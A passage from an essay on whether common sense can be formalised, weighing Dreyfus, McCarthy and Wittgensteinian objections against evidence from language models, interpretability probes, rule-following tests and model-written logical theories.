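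This is good evidence for the doubt about inference, because a machine can evidently handle much everyday reasoning without deriving sentences from axioms. It is weak evidence for the doubt about statement, because building a useful machine without translating common-sense facts into logic doesn't show that the translation is impossible. The models also learned from sentences, and people do write down facts such as that eggs break, in picture books and in advice on packing shopping.

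### What the Dreyfuses expected of neural networks

A language model is a neural network, a large number of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Networks were small and newly fashionable in 1988, when Dreyfus and Dreyfus discussed them at the end of their essay. The brothers suspected that common sense was a matter of responding to a vast number of special cases. If so, a network could learn the cases without any theory that covered them. If networks succeeded, they might show that Heidegger, the later Wittgenstein and the early network builder Frank Rosenblatt had been right that people behave intelligently without a theory of the world.

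The Dreyfuses were far from sure this would happen. They thought network research might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail", as logical AI had.

The Dreyfuses' main worry was generalisation. A trained network should treat new cases of the same type alike, but a type can be defined in more than one way. When a network gives an unexpected answer, it may have failed to generalise, or it may have been using a different definition of the type. The Dreyfuses compared this to the number series in intelligence tests, which have more than one possible continuation, although most people agree on the reasonable one. Designers could build a network so that it never made certain generalisations, but then it would have only the intelligence they had put into it for one context, and could not adapt to others. They concluded that a network might need the size and structure of a brain to share our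 sense of what is reasonable, and that to learn from its own experience as people do, it would also need human desires and emotions, and a body that can get hurt.

This has turned out to be wrong for written questions. Language models have no bodies and have never been hungry, yet they extend everyday words to new cases much as people do. This is probably because human writing reflects people's sense of what resembles what, so a model can learn that sense without living the life that produced it. Collins, who thought that people can learn much practical understanding through talk, was closer to the truth on this point than Dreyfus. The Dreyfuses also noted that networks were bad at solving problems step by step. They distrusted the researchers who promised to fix this, but networks now write long mathematical proofs.

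The brothers' argument held up better on physical tasks. A model that recognises a cooking pot but makes a robot grip it awkwardly may well lack something that people get from having hands. But adding one written instruction about the handles corrected that mistake, so in this case what the model lacked was easy to put into words.

### Two senses of "formal"

The success of language models does not prove McCarthy right. A language model is formal in the sense that it is a mathematical object that runs on a digital computer, but McCarthy's claim was that common sense could be formal in a different sense, written as sentences in logic.

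Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that older programs represented a word as a symbol, while a language model represents it as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

Here is an invented network small enough to calculate by hand. It represents "egg" as (0.8, 0.3) and "spoon" as (0.1, 0.9). To score "cloth" as a later word in a story about dropping something, it multiplies the first number by 5 and the second by −2, and adds the results:

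- egg: 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.4
- spoon: 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3

The network therefore predicts a cloth after a dropped egg but not after a dropped spoon. Each step of the calculation follows an exact rule, and a logician could write all of it in first-order logic. But the resulting sentences would be about numbers, and none would state that eggs break. Nor does the network use a rule of inference to get from "the egg fell" to "the egg broke".

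A trained network is formal in the sense that a pocket calculator is, because it follows exact rules for arithmetic. McCarthy wanted sentences about the world and rules for deriving more of them, and his critics doubted that this would work. The success of trained networks doesn't answer their doubts. It does refute the claim, which Dreyfus made in his early work, that no digital computer could cope with ambiguity, since the networks run on digital computers and can identify the right sense of "pen".

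### Looking for facts inside a network

A network could still contain something like sentences, even though nobody put them there. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reviews the methods researchers use to look for them.

One method locates a single fact inside a language model. Researchers gave GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They scrambled the numbers that represented the tower, so that the answer disappeared, then restored the original numbers layer by layer and found that certain numbers in a middle layer did most to bring it back. After they adjusted that layer, the model answered "Rome" and advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A logical store that contained in(EiffelTower, Rome) could answer both questions,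 so the model had something less general than a stored sentence.

Other researchers train a probe, a small program that reads one kind of fact from a network's activity. Probes could detect whether square e4 held a black tile in a network that had learned the board game Othello. When the researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network's moves suited a white tile, which suggests that it was using the information. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that determines which name goes with which country to recover facts such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). This looks much like McCarthy's notation.

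A probe finds only what someone has trained it to look for. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a more open-ended method on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network to re-express Claude's activity with 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning people could understand, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Chalmers points out that most such units stand for concepts, which are only parts of facts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that deals with whole propositions. It calculates how strongly each unit counts in favour of a given proposition.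 For example, one unit scores 2.36 for the proposition that a picture shows the digit 3.

These results are only weak evidence against the doubt that common sense can be stated. They show that some of what a network learned without axioms matches sentences people can write. But researchers can probe only for knowledge they can put into a sentence, so probing could never reveal knowledge that cannot be stated.

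The units without a clear meaning are harder to assess. The Dreyfuses had noticed such units in a small network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched features such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing anyone could name, and teaching the network one more relationship could change what some of them detected. The brothers concluded that such features could not be the basis of a theory. Researchers have since used a better method to name millions of features in a far larger network. The remaining features may need even better methods, or there may be no words for them.

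### Who decides whether an answer is correct?

Some followers of Wittgenstein think all this evidence is irrelevant, because a model has only the writing of people who sit on chairs and complain when they break, and takes no part in their life. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that a conversation with a model is a new kind of language game, in which one side carries all the responsibility.

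Suppose a chatbot tells Anna that an old chair is safe, and the chair collapses under her. Only people can judge that the answer was wrong or be held responsible for it. The chatbot's words counted as advice only because Anna took them that way. Fenoglio holds that asserting something means putting yourself in a position where others can challenge you and hold you to what you said, and that a model is not in such a position.

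Fenoglio considers evidence that seems to count against his view. In one experiment, the researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and checked whether the model would report it. Models sometimes did, but very unreliably. Fenoglio replies that no behaviour could meet his criterion, because the criterion concerns a speaker's standing among other speakers. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing.

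This makes his argument safe from counterexamples, but it also means the argument predicts no task at which models will fail. McCarthy made the same complaint about Shanker. Even if Fenoglio is right that models make no assertions, they may still draw every everyday conclusion that people draw. His argument therefore supports none of the three doubts about formalising common sense.

Other readers of Wittgenstein take a more favourable view of language models. According to Fenoglio's survey, Mallory uses Wittgenstein's view that meaning is not something inner to explain how a model can use language coherently without understanding it as people do. O'Connor asks whether models are our fellow players in language games, and concludes that their behaviour alone cannot settle the question.

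A compatibilist could also point to machines that develop their own signals. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of simple agents without human text. Each agent saw only its own state but needed to know its partner's to complete a joint task, and the two could exchange only seven different signals. The agents learned to signal their own states and to detect when the signal echoed back to them differed from the one they had meant to send. Their signals resemble the language of the builders in the *Investigations*, whose few words have a use in shared work. Fenoglio could reply that the designers still decided what counted as success.

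### A test based on quus

The other Wittgensteinian objection is that models match patterns without following rules. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) started from Kripke's quus. A model's training text is a finite record of use that fits many rules, so good scores on more examples do not show that the model has learned the intended rule. They proposed testing instead whether a model can state a general rule and keep applying it as the cases get harder, and tried this on ten openly available models.

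In one experiment, the researchers used 214 pairs of school arithmetic problems. The first problem of a pair might be about Janet, who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to give a formula for her income, (a − b − c) × d. It then had to apply its own formula to a second problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485. The researchers also asked the model to solve the second problem directly, and repeated the test with larger numbers.

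| Model | Second problem, solved directly | Solved with the model's own formula | The same, with the largest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models seem equally good at finding formulas but differ in how well they apply them. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 problems. It solved 181 of these with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the largest ones, although the formula for each problem was the same.

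In another experiment, each model received a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write out every step. Between 5-digit and 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B's correct sums fell from 90 to 39 per cent, and those of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to none. Some decline is normal, because longer sums leave more room for slips. If Qwen3-32B made random slips at a constant rate per digit, its score would fall to about 48 per cent (0.9⁷), not far above its actual score. Llama's would fall only to 25 per cent, so its collapse needs another explanation. More tellingly, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps, so it usually reached the right number without carrying out the rule it had been given.

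These are small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about the best ones of late 2026. The experiments also cannot answer the philosophical argument. A perfect score on 35 digits would satisfy Kripke's sceptic no more than one on 5, whether a model or a person achieved it. The tests do measure reliability, which matters in practice. Barman and colleagues accept that tools may help, and an obvious remedy is for the model to state the rule and leave the derivation to another program.

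### Can models write the axioms?

This remedy would revive McCarthy's programme, but with a language model instead of people writing the logical sentences. A solver, a program that searches for whatever satisfies or follows from those sentences, would do the reasoning.

In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) combined a language model with a logical solver and tested the system on McCarthy's variations of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In the original puzzle, both groups must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy listed the variations in 1998, including one in which only one missionary and one cannibal can row, to test whether a new fact could be added to a formalism without starting over. The language model first writes down relevant facts in English, including ones the puzzle omits, such as that crossing changes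 where the boat is. It then translates them into a logical language for actions and revises its work when the solver reports problems. The system solved seven variations unaided, and the others needed an average of 3.1 manual corrections. GPT-4 on its own solved three, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, also solved seven.

Newer models write much larger theories. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) asked models to write rules for answering questions about pictures and videos, in a logical language that allows defaults. One useful default is to answer "no" unless "yes" follows. Each model was given an empty file, a solver, 100 examples with answers and one hour. On questions about real photographs, a hand-written theory of 57 rules answered 77.5 per cent correctly.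 Claude Sonnet 4.6's theories averaged 98.8 per cent with about 175 rules, while GPT-5 scored only 41.8 per cent, mostly because its rules often gave no answer.

An hour is far less than the person-years spent on Cyc, so this weakens the doubt about scale. But the researchers supplied the facts about each picture, such as that object 2718 is a yellow frisbee, and broke each question into steps beforehand. The rules cover selecting, counting and comparing things, but not what a frisbee is for.

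*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) addresses facts that a problem leaves out. One example, from a children's workbook, is the false claim that the arctic fox turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A logic solver cannot reject this claim, because the text does not state what white does to sunlight. In the paper's method, a language model proposes missing sentences, such as that a fox that turns white reflects the sun, and the solver tries again after each one. The researchers tested the method on logic problems with some of the everyday information removed. On one set, a method that relied on the solver alone scored 43 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, scored 71 per cent by taking the most common answer from repeated attempts, and the combined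 method scored 81 per cent.

The combination works because the model supplies the common sense. A sentence counts as common sense if the model rates it as true without any context. In the fox example, the solver reached the right verdict without the most useful fact, since none of the added sentences mentions snow or hiding from prey. In law, where missing assumptions matter more, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models often failed to identify the unstated assumptions an argument needed, even when told to look for them.

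There is also some doubt about how much the logic contributes. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three models to turn scheduling problems and puzzles into programs. In 85 per cent of them, the model began solving the problem in its own notes before it wrote the program. Most programs then worked the answer out again, but 9 per cent copied at least part of it from the notes, including any mistakes. When the researchers replaced names and times with placeholders, nearly all of this stopped and accuracy did not fall. The models could therefore state the problem in general terms, which is what McCarthy had wanted from the advice taker's premises.

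### Checked proofs and unchecked axioms

A solver can reason correctly from sentences that misstate the facts. Suppose a club admits only people over 18, and a model writes "under 18" by mistake. With either version, the solver answers "yes" when asked whether anyone can get in. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 translations by language models and found 260 that gave the right verdict but did not mean the same as the reference version. To catch such errors, they trained another language model to judge whether a translation fits its problem. Given one good and one bad translation, it rates the good one higher about 96 per cent of the time. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an ambiguous sentence may have no single formal counterpart, so for everyday language there may be no one right version to compare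 with.

Mathematics, where this problem is small, shows what machine-written logic can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports on the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

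Even in mathematics, someone has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a theorem which implies, for example, that an unbroken curve over a closed interval has a highest point. Lean accepts all three as well formed. One leaves out a condition and is false. Another changes the order of "every" and "some", so it states only that for every point on the curve there is one at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version without indicating that the intended theorem was still unproved.

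People can make this check for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on its terms. The computer confirms that each line of the proof follows from definitions and earlier lines, so nobody has to judge those lines by eye.

Commonsense axioms are different because they do not follow from earlier sentences, so a checker cannot confirm them. For example, someone has to check the axiom that a raw egg cracks when a cook taps it on a rigid bowl against what happens to real eggs, including when the tap is slow or the bowl is paper. Models could probably write in a short time as many such axioms as Cyc has, which would remove much of the labour that made the task look hopeless. But people could not review them all, so models would have to do most of the checking too. The logic would then depend on the judgement of a network that had learned about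 eggs from how people write about them.
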